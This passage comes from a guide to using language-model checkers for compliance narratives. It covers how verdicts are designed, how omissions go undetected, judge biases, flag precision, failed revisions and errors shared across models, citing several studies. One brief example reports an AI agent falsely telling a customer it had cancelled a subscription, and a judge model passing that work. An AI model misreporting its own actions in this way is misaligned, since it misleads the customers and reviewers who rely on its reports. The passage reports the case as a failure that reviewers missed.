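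*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines 3,211 failed runs and attributes failure less to isolated first attempts than to later problems with repair, verification and agreement. This is compatible with errors beginning in the draft, since an error must exist before a later stage can fail to repair it. The false sentence about HR, for example, begins in the draft but survives because no later stage receives the interview notes that contradict it.

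## How a model checks a narrative against policy, and what it misses

The company could ask the checker whether the leaver narrative complies with the access policy. A more careful design has the checker split the policy into separate requirements and, for each one, find the relevant passage in the narrative, choose a verdict and give a reason.

### One check, step by step

The access policy has two rules, each with two requirements. The table, invented like the rest of the example, shows what a good checker would do with them.

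| Requirement | Passage in the narrative | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers lose their system access | IT disables a leaver's access | Met | The narrative describes the removal |
| They lose it within one business day | "promptly" | Not shown | The narrative gives no deadline |
| Someone reviews access every quarter | Access is reviewed quarterly | Met | The intervals match |
| The reviewer cannot grant access | "a manager" | Not shown | The manager may have the power to grant access |

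A verdict of "not met" means the narrative contradicts the rule, as it would if the drafter had copied "within five business days" from last year's version. "Promptly" doesn't contradict the rule, and IT may be meeting the deadline, so the verdict here is "not shown". The chain should flag both verdicts, because someone has to find out what IT actually does. If it flagged only "not met", this narrative would pass.

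Likewise, "met" means only that the narrative describes what the policy requires. The first requirement passes because the narrative describes a removal, regardless of what happened to the 25 leavers in the ticket log.

The prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, which an intern at Erste Bank in Austria built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in much the same way. It read a 50-page lending policy one paragraph at a time and kept only the paragraphs that placed a concrete requirement on the content of a loan application and could be checked using the information in a sample application. The model then compared each application with one rule at a time. It could choose "compliant", "non-compliant", "missing information", "manual review required" or the name of a permitted policy exception.

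A requirement that the model leaves off the list never gets checked, and models can be poor at writing complete lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, and had them either judge single words or write out every word that fit. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of correct items found with the share of answers that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. From the smallest to the largest model in one family, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. These models answered without reasoning first, and the gap between judging and listing almost vanished when GPT-5.1 could reason.

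Erste Bank's prototype did well at this step, extracting 34 to 36 rules in each of five runs. Of the 37 distinct rules, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. Taking one paragraph at a time probably helped. An expert can also read through a few dozen rules before the bank uses them, which is much less work than reading every application.

### Whether the rule affects the verdict

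A correct verdict does not prove that the checker used the policy. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then altered the rule and left the case unchanged. On average, the verdict changed in 5.3% of cases when they deleted the rule, 8.2% when they replaced it with a rule from another area, and 7.0% when they turned "must" into "must not". With the correct rule, the four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time.

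Most of these cases were probably easy to judge without the rule. In the few where deleting the rule turned a right verdict into a wrong one, swapping it changed between 73% and 100% of verdicts. The test also cut each rule off after 300 characters, which sometimes removed the part that mattered. All five models are fairly old and have downloadable weights. The low percentages therefore don't show that models ignore rules in general.

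A checker is likely to fail where a company's own rule is unusually strict. Company policies resemble one another, so a model that goes by common practice will usually be right, but it will miss these exceptions. If a policy requires accounts to be closed within one business day and most companies allow three, the checker might accept three. The company can test for this by changing "one business day" to "one hour" in a copy of the policy. A checker that reads the rule should then flag a narrative that promises to close an account within a day.

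Making the model quote the relevant clause before giving its verdict did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the models that Sadhu's team tested. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases that the instruction was supposed to help with.

### Omissions

Models are much worse at detecting missing text than text that should not be there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and software changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71.2%. Three of the models also looked for inserted lines, and scored at least 86.2% on software changes and about 99.5% on poetry.

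Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. When the researchers put a marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A control template can similarly require the drafter to write "not stated in the interview notes" where a fact is missing.

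All 14 models are now old, and the best of them already did well on number sequences. But the weakness also appears in later work on harder material, where the checker has no complete text to compare against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one error. The researchers tested eight judge designs and measured how often each scored the flawed note below the sound one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

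In practice, a checker sees one document, with no paired version to compare it against. Under that condition, the best of the designs that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the notes without one, which is hardly better than flagging at random. These judges could not reason before answering. A judge from another model family that could reason first detected about 20% of the notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate below 4%.

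Listing the facts first helped more. In one method, a model extracted the important facts from the consultation transcript without seeing the note, then looked for each fact in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure, with time to reason, flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the sound ones. According to *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of commercial note-writing products, that prompt found 58.9% of the omissions graded as critical. Neither method's threshold carried over to real notes from those products, so a company would have to set its own using narratives it knows to be sound.

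The access policy gives the checker a list of what a narrative should contain, so a missing deadline or reviewer is fairly easy to find. The list does not help the checker notice that the draft failed to mention the contractors in the previous section, whom the process left out. To find that omission, the checker would need the interview notes, and would have to list the facts in them and look for each one in the narrative.

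People miss omissions as well. In an experiment that the clinical paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. They caught other errors at roughly the same rate, whereas the models did poorly mainly on omissions.

### Vague words accepted as compliance

A checker might treat the one-day requirement as met because "promptly" is on the right subject and sounds like a deadline. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured this kind of mistake using short science answers and ten-point checklists. Where an answer lacked a point, it often had a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of the missing points as present, but only 0.1% of the present points as missing.

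Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove many of the errors. In the leaver example, "removes access on time" is loose enough that the checker may accept "promptly". Changing the line to "states a deadline of one business day or less" should make that mistake much less likely.

A checker can identify a problem in its explanation and still accept it. The judge in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a fairly small model, reviewed records of work by AI agents. One agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although the record mentioned no subscription. The judge checked all six steps and passed the work. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge cited the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. A person who sampled the explanations for "met" verdicts could catch some of these mistakes.

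The ability to see past exact wording is also a large reason models are useful here. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) describes a privacy policy with a promise to verify people's identity before giving them access to their data. An older tool missed the implied right of access, but a language model recognised it. On one compliance task, the best model reached an F1 of 89.9%, against 68.7% for an earlier tool called PolicyChecker. Very strict instructions would make models less likely to be too lenient about "promptly", but they would probably also produce false alarms on sound narratives with unusual wording.

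### Exceptions, cross-references and several faults at once

Suppose the access policy also allowed accounts to stay open during a legal investigation, "as defined in the retention policy". A checker without the retention policy could not determine whether a narrative used the exception correctly. The correct verdict would be "not shown", even if the narrative were sound.

Erste Bank's lending policy refers to 38 other documents. The prototype checked 11 applications against 36 rules and returned "missing information" in 25 of the 396 checks, mostly because a rule pointed to a document it didn't have. It handled references within the policy better, in some cases correctly linking a rule to an exception that appeared only in another paragraph.

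The applications contained 13 known policy exceptions, and the prototype flagged 11 of them. In one of the two it missed, the application listed conditions from an earlier loan without making clear whether they applied to the new one, so the model did not flag that the new loan had none. In the other, the model recognised the exception but returned "compliant" because the application had already disclosed it. That answer is reasonable if the question is whether the applicant followed the procedure, but wrong if the next stage needs a list of all exceptions. The instructions should therefore specify whether the checker must report exceptions that have already been disclosed.

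Looking for several faults at once is also harder than testing a single rule. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real company accounts with added violations of accounting rules. The models did well when asked about one rule, but much worse when they had to pick out the broken rule from a set or find several violations at once. Most of their errors came from incomplete coverage or from attributing a violation to the wrong place.

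The leaver chain's instruction, "List every point where the narrative departs from the policy", is the harder kind. Asking about each requirement separately should help, though it multiplies the number of checks. The reasons a model gives also need checking. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models could identify some errors in financial statements but struggled to explain them or cite the relevant standards.

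### Breaches spread over several steps or records

A narrative can comply sentence by sentence and still describe a process that breaks the policy. Suppose HR sends IT a list of leavers every Friday, and IT disables their access within one business day of receiving it. Someone who leaves just after the list goes out can keep access for more than a week. To catch this, the checker has to add the two intervals. If it compares only the sentence about IT with the policy, it will find the expected "one business day" and miss the delay.

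Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a similar weakness in a working system that takes food and drink orders. A model judged each conversation, and human reviewers then read the full transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the model had caught two. The model was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that depended on earlier turns, such as losing track of what was in the customer's basket.

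The judge had flagged many of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected faults, 114 of which concerned basket contents or order confirmation. But its scoring guide covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The gate did not use these scores and stopped none of the 220 conversations. This was one company's system, and it was badly connected, but a compliance chain could make the same mistake. If the form for flags offers only "missing deadline" and "missing owner", the weekly list may be filed under a misleading heading or not recorded.

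Other breaches do not show in the documents the checker receives. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) defines these violations as actions that look acceptable because the model's input lacks the facts that would show otherwise. The three late removals are an example.

Giving the model the ticket log may not be enough. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a single model judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations that a grading system with fixed checks had caught. When given the complete logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. An ordinary program can find the late removals without error by comparing two dates for each of the 25 leavers. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also uses fixed rules, with a model extracting facts from confidentiality agreements and explicit rules making the decision.

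### Where the policy has no answer

The access policy allows one business day to remove a leaver's access, but has no rule on when that day begins. Someone might stop work in March and stay on the payroll until June. One auditor might flag a narrative that counts from June while another might pass it, and both could defend their reading.

Different models seem to settle such questions in similar ways. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. All the graders received the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer. On two of the questions, which accounted for ten of the answers, the examiners agreed with one another as closely as the three models studied in most detail did.

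The disagreement came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision, a case the grading rules did not cover. Two examiners considered the reasoning good and gave between 6 and 8 points out of 10, while the third considered it unusable and gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers in or near the higher range and three fell in between. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, but not all of its scores fell within that examiner's range.

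The three models that the researchers examined most closely identified the missing provision in every explanation, but they treated its absence as less serious than the strict examiner did.

The evidence is thin, with three disputed answers and a majority of only two people, and the study cannot establish that the lenient reading was wrong. But it does show that agreement between models can be a poor sign that a rule is clear. On all 15 answers, the three closely studied models scored 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, while the three examiners scored 0.36. A company that had replaced its examiners with those models would have seen more agreement and might never have learned that its rules had a gap.

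A checker therefore needs a verdict for questions that the policy leaves open, and those questions should go to whoever owns the policy. The model may not use this verdict even when it is available. Erste Bank's prototype chose "manual review required" in two of its 396 checks, once because the rule's requirements were unclear. Few of the checks may have involved open questions, but a company should still test the option with a question it knows to be open.

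### Biases of model judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and describes several known biases. A judge may prefer the first of two answers, favour longer ones, overrate weak reasoning in fluent prose, or prefer text from related models. The last is an obvious concern when the same model drafts and checks a narrative. Hiding the drafting model's name is one remedy, though the checker may still favour a style like its own. The size of this effect for control narratives is an open question.

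In the study of clinical notes, changing one judge model's prompt mostly changed how readily it flagged notes, and did little to help it tell flawed notes from sound ones. When it checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note, it flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the sound ones. When the researchers told it to check for missing information as well, the figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no brought them down to 4.7% and 5.7%.

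A small change to the instructions for another judge in the study worked better. The original instructions included a line stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting the line didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions did. Detection was 13.1% with the line deleted and 25.6% with it replaced, while the false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%.

Checkers also err in different directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was lenient in Zhu's test, while Erste Bank's prototype tended to flag too much. Sadhu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to spot unsafe content, as a compliance checker. It answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time and was right in 51% of cases, about the same as chance. A company can't assume that its checker errs on the side of caution, and has to measure both missed violations and false alarms again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

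### How many flags are right

Even a good checker can produce mostly false flags if defects are rare. Let *p* be the share of narratives with a defect, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Then:

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the assumed figures, this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, which matches the 40 true flags out of 135. The table changes one assumption at a time, still for 1,000 narratives.

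| Invented figures | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| False alarm rate of 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 200 narratives with a defect | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 10 narratives with a defect | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Perfect detection barely improves the share of flags that are correct, because it leaves all 95 false flags in place. Cutting false alarms improves it far more. The last row shows that as a company fixes its defects, a larger share of the flags will be false, even though the checker has not changed.

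Ten of the 865 passed narratives have a defect, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% before the check. The lower rate makes the remaining defects hard to find by hand, since someone reading passed narratives at random would find a defect in about one of every 87.

False alarms also build up when a checker tests many requirements. If it wrongly flags 2.6% of the requirements that a narrative meets, and its errors are unrelated, it will raise at least one false flag on about 10% of sound narratives with four requirements. With 36 rules, as at Erste Bank, the figure would be about 61%. Testing each requirement separately may find more defects, but it requires a very low false alarm rate on each one.

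Real checkers can produce a similar mix. *PROBE* (2026), a study of auditing AI agents for policy violations, compared a model judge with human labels on 207 items. The judge flagged 159 items, while the human labelers flagged 42. It caught 38 of those 42, or about 90%, but only 24% of its flags were right. Two of the paper's authors supplied the labels, so an outsider might have labeled some items differently, though hardly enough to account for 121 false alarms.

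### Flagging and rewriting

The earlier figure that 53% to 94% of revisions were wrong comes from *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026). The study covered 14 combinations of model, task and method. In some, three copies of a model debated a problem over five rounds, while in others a single model reviewed its own answer.

The researchers counted a "detection" whenever a model changed an answer, then checked whether the new answer was right. Models varied widely in how often they changed answers. In debates on one set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 did so 9.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.3%. But in all 14 groups, more than half of the changed answers were wrong. Gemini had the lowest share of wrong changes, 53%, in debates on graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the highest, 94%, on school mathematics.

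Debate still raised accuracy in some groups. GPT-4.1 rose from 36.7% to 45.2% on competition mathematics, and Gemini from 68.6% to 74.1% on the science questions. This is possible because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy, while correcting a wrong answer raises it. Most of GPT-4.1's improvement came in the first round of revision, and the paper suggests that majority voting among the three copies may explain it.

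Scores fell in other groups. Llama's fell from 42% to 33% in debate, and GPT-4.1's fell two points when it reviewed its own answers to the science questions. The paper reports that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with losses of this size. To judge a reviser, a company therefore needs to know how often it makes correct text wrong, as well as what share of its revisions are wrong.

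All the tasks were in mathematics and science, and the models are now old. Current models would surely solve more of the problems. But these problems, like Barrak's exam questions, contain all the information needed to answer them. IT's deadline is missing, so a stronger model still cannot calculate it and may only guess more convincingly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the same range applied to the 40 true flags in the assumed figures. A reviser that acted on all of them would leave between 21 and 38 narratives still wrong. If the chain drops each flag after the revision, nothing would mark those narratives.

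Some corrections are safe to automate. If a narrative cites the wrong section number, a model can copy the right one from the policy. The deadline and the reviewer's identity are facts about the company, so the checker should prompt someone to supply them instead of filling them in. It can still suggest wording, as long as the suggestion appears beside the original sentence and the flag stays open until someone confirms the facts.

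## Why different models miss the same errors

A company worried about what its checker misses can add a second checker from another developer. In the earlier example, the second checker caught eight of the first one's ten misses, but only because the example assumed that their errors were unrelated. In practice, two models that compare the same narrative with the same policy often miss the same defects.

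### The joint miss rate

Let *p*₁ be the share of defects that the first checker misses and *p*₂ the share that the second misses. The share that both miss is:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the error correlation. When it is zero, only the first term remains, which is the overlap expected by chance.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each checker scores 1 for every defect it misses and 0 for every defect it catches, the first checker's average score is *p*₁ and its standard deviation is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)). The product of the two checkers' scores on a defect is 1 only when both miss it, so the average product is the joint miss rate. This average equals *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of the scores, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the same formula to analyse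 false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*.

Each checker in the example misses 20% of defects. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same defect 4% of the time. With an assumed correlation of 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.104, or 10.4%. Of the 50 visible defects, the first checker misses ten on average, and the second catches 4.8 of those instead of the eight it would catch if their errors were unrelated. Both miss the other 5.2, so the second checker has a 52% chance of missing a defect that the first has missed.

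False alarms also overlap, which saves the person reading the flags some work. The table uses the same correlation for misses and false alarms, though in real checkers the two correlations may well differ.

| Assumed correlation | Defects both miss | Of the first checker's 10 misses, caught by the second | False flags when either flag counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 | about 181 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 6.4 | about 163 |
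| 0.4 | 10.4% | 4.8 | about 146 |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 2.4 | about 121 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 95 |

Correlated errors also make a second checker less effective at removing false flags. If both checkers must flag a narrative for the flag to stand, about 10 false flags remain when their errors are unrelated, but about 44 remain when the errors have a correlation of 0.4.

The second checker's accuracy matters about as much as how different it is from the first. If it missed only 10% of defects, with the correlation still at 0.4, the joint miss rate would fall to 6.8%. Halving the correlation instead would lower it to 7.2%. A second checker that was more different but less accurate could make the result worse. If it missed 35% of defects, with a correlation of 0.2, the pair would miss 10.8%, slightly more than the original pair.

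How often two models are both wrong depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each one is. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. If the better model errs only where the other does, both are wrong 5% of the time, ten times as often.

### Similar models and shared inputs

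Two AI models can miss the same error because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Both may, for example, wrongly treat "promptly" as a specific deadline. A checker that interprets the word differently might catch the error.

Different models can also miss the same error because they received the same inadequate material, as when the shared document index failed to return the rule about who may review access. Similarly, a checklist that wrongly limits the policy to employees would mislead every model that used it. Switching models does not help in these cases, so someone has to fix the index or the checklist.

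*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that software written by AI agents can pass its tests and still be wrong if the code and the tests come from the same misreading of the specification. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading, for example from the first agent's code or explanations. A compliance checker that reads the drafter's explanation of a policy can pick up the drafter's misreading in the same way.

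The three late removals are an extreme case of a shared input failure. Without the ticket log, every checker misses all three, so the joint miss rate is 100% however many checkers are used. The correlation between two checkers' misses can't be calculated on these cases, because neither checker's result varies. A low correlation measured on visible defects would give no reassurance about these removals.

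Models miss some of the same errors because certain defects are harder to spot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 of the 50 visible defects are easy and any checker misses each one 7% of the time, while the other ten are hard and any checker misses each one 71% of the time. Two checkers whose errors are otherwise unrelated would each miss about 20% overall, and their error correlation would be about 0.4 even if they had no peculiar habits in common.

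A company can investigate why two models missed the same defects by repeating the check on those defects, first with a different model and the same documents, then with the same model and fuller documents. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a more general version of this comparison, testing whether independence of model, context, criterion or responsibility reduces shared failures. It argues that model diversity alone should not count as independence if a different model does not help once the other factors are held constant.

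### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a voting system takes the majority's output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

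Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

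Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so one university's teaching doesn't explain the overlap.

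Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made the results wrong in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson attributed the faults they described to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical computing. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment exposed problems in it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), however, lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the causes. On Knight and Leveson's account, the experiment is mainly a precedent for similar minds making similar mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that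 minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce such failures.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper studied one problem and concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, which leaves open whether they are still worth having.

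*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents and the original specification. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Either the specification was less clear than Knight and Leveson believed, or both people and models make mistakes on its hard parts.

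Majority voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Correlated errors can therefore make the gain from a second or third version smaller than theory predicts, but still large enough to be useful.

### Shared wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors across more than 350 language models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

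When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Averaged across all pairs of models, this happened 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, Helm, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On Hugging Face's larger leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers, so a better model may not give a better second opinion.

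This measure considers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the ρ in the formula depends on how often they go wrong together. If two checkers can only pass or flag an item, and both are wrong about the same defect, they must have given the same verdict.

If a drafting model fills a gap by assuming the usual procedure, such as HR notifying IT of each departure, a checking model that makes the same assumption is unlikely to flag it. Kim and colleagues simulated a simple form of this by using one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. The effect was strongest for models from the same developer.

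### How many votes a panel is worth

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language problems. In two sets, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they had to choose the more plausible of two explanations. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

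Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ̄)

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation over all pairs. The judges count as *k* votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one vote if their errors are identical. On the MNLI set, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. The two checkers in the example, with their assumed correlation of 0.4, count as about 1.4 votes.

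Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the nine judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The real panels were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

| Problem set | Independent prediction | Panel's majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |

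The unanimous verdicts are probably the most worrying for a compliance department. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI problems and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was simply the one most people chose. But even on problems where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

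Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth slightly, to 1.9 votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that did better on one task and worse on another.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. Errors were only slightly more correlated in pairs from the same family than in other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Difficulty explained only part of the overlap. After Kohli sorted the problems into ten levels by how much people disagreed, between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained.

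### When a correlated panel still wins

A similar panel outperformed each of its members in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined seven model families with three prompts to make 21 judges. The judges checked 12,726 computer-generated product descriptions, each paired with a claim such as "colour: silver". They decided whether the description supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open, which is close to a policy checker's "met", "not met" and "not shown".

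The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so by Kohli's formula their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average judge.

The effective number of votes measures how far a panel falls short of an independent one. Whether the panel will beat its best member also depends on how often the judges are wrong and how much better the best one is than the rest. The average judge was wrong on about 32% of problems in Kohli's MNLI test and 12% in SynthAVE. Putting those averages into the joint-miss formula gives a rough estimate that when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 59% of the time in Kohli's test and about 44% in SynthAVE. The majority therefore tended to side with the error in Kohli's test, but could more often outvote it in SynthAVE.

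On SNLI, one judge was also much more accurate than the others, and majority voting let them outvote it. A company with one much better checker could lose accuracy in the same way by adding weaker ones and taking a vote.

However, SynthAVE's reference labels favour the panel. Each description came with a label from the process that generated it, and the researchers accepted that label without further review if the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did in 89% of cases. An expert later inspected 400 of these accepted labels and disagreed with 12. From this, the researchers estimate that about 2% of all the final labels are wrong in cases where the panel was wrong too. In the worst case, where the best single judge was right in all of them, its true accuracy would match or exceed the panel's, so the panel's three-point lead is less secure than it looks.

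Here, unlike in Kohli's test, varying the model family clearly helped more than varying the prompt. Three judges from different families, using one prompt, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family given three prompts. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

### What pairing families gains

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether lower correlation between families leads to fewer shared errors. They gave a fixed set of claims from five datasets to 15 models from five families, all with downloadable weights, and examined 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. Besides the models' answers, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

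With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accepted, fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest was the overlap expected by chance between two imperfect models. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

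This comparison used the probes, while a compliance chain normally works with written verdicts, but comparing the probes with the models' answers led to a similar conclusion about accuracy. When the researchers adjusted both to return "true" equally often, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so the probes shared fewer mistakes because they made fewer.

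*When Does a Second Model Help?* also cannot separate the benefit of using a different reviewer from the benefit of using a better one. The mixed pair of reviews that did well in the earlier comparison did not find significantly more of the 150 planted errors than two reviews by the outside company's strongest model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

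Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without knowing, by using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as a claim that 61 is less than 72 and a second claim that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they share an error because both have accepted the false one.

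The false agreement rate is at least the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs. In six of these pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the test exposes six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's verdicts are consistent, so the test cannot distinguish them from correct verdicts.

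A company could adapt this to the leaver narrative by asking each checker, in separate runs, about these two claims:

- The narrative states a deadline of one business day or less.
- The narrative does not state a deadline of one business day or less.

If both checkers accept two contradictory claims, something is wrong and a person should review the results. If both read "promptly" as a one-day deadline, they will probably accept the first claim and reject the second, and the test won't flag a problem. Staff would also have to write each pair carefully, because if both claims could be true, accepting both wouldn't indicate an error.

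On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, depending on the dataset. Without any labels, the test could prove that at least 2% to 11% was false. These figures are medians, calculated after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The test is weakest on models that answer consistently, which are the ones a company would most want to use. It can therefore detect some shared errors without labels, but finding none is not evidence that the checkers are right.

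A probe trained only to recognise true claims worked best for finding particular errors that two models shared. It ranked suspicious claims more accurately than a detector trained specifically on shared errors.

### A different kind of judge

A checker that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and the Decider, with three recent, inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgements of work ranging from chemistry answers to learners' essays. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation.

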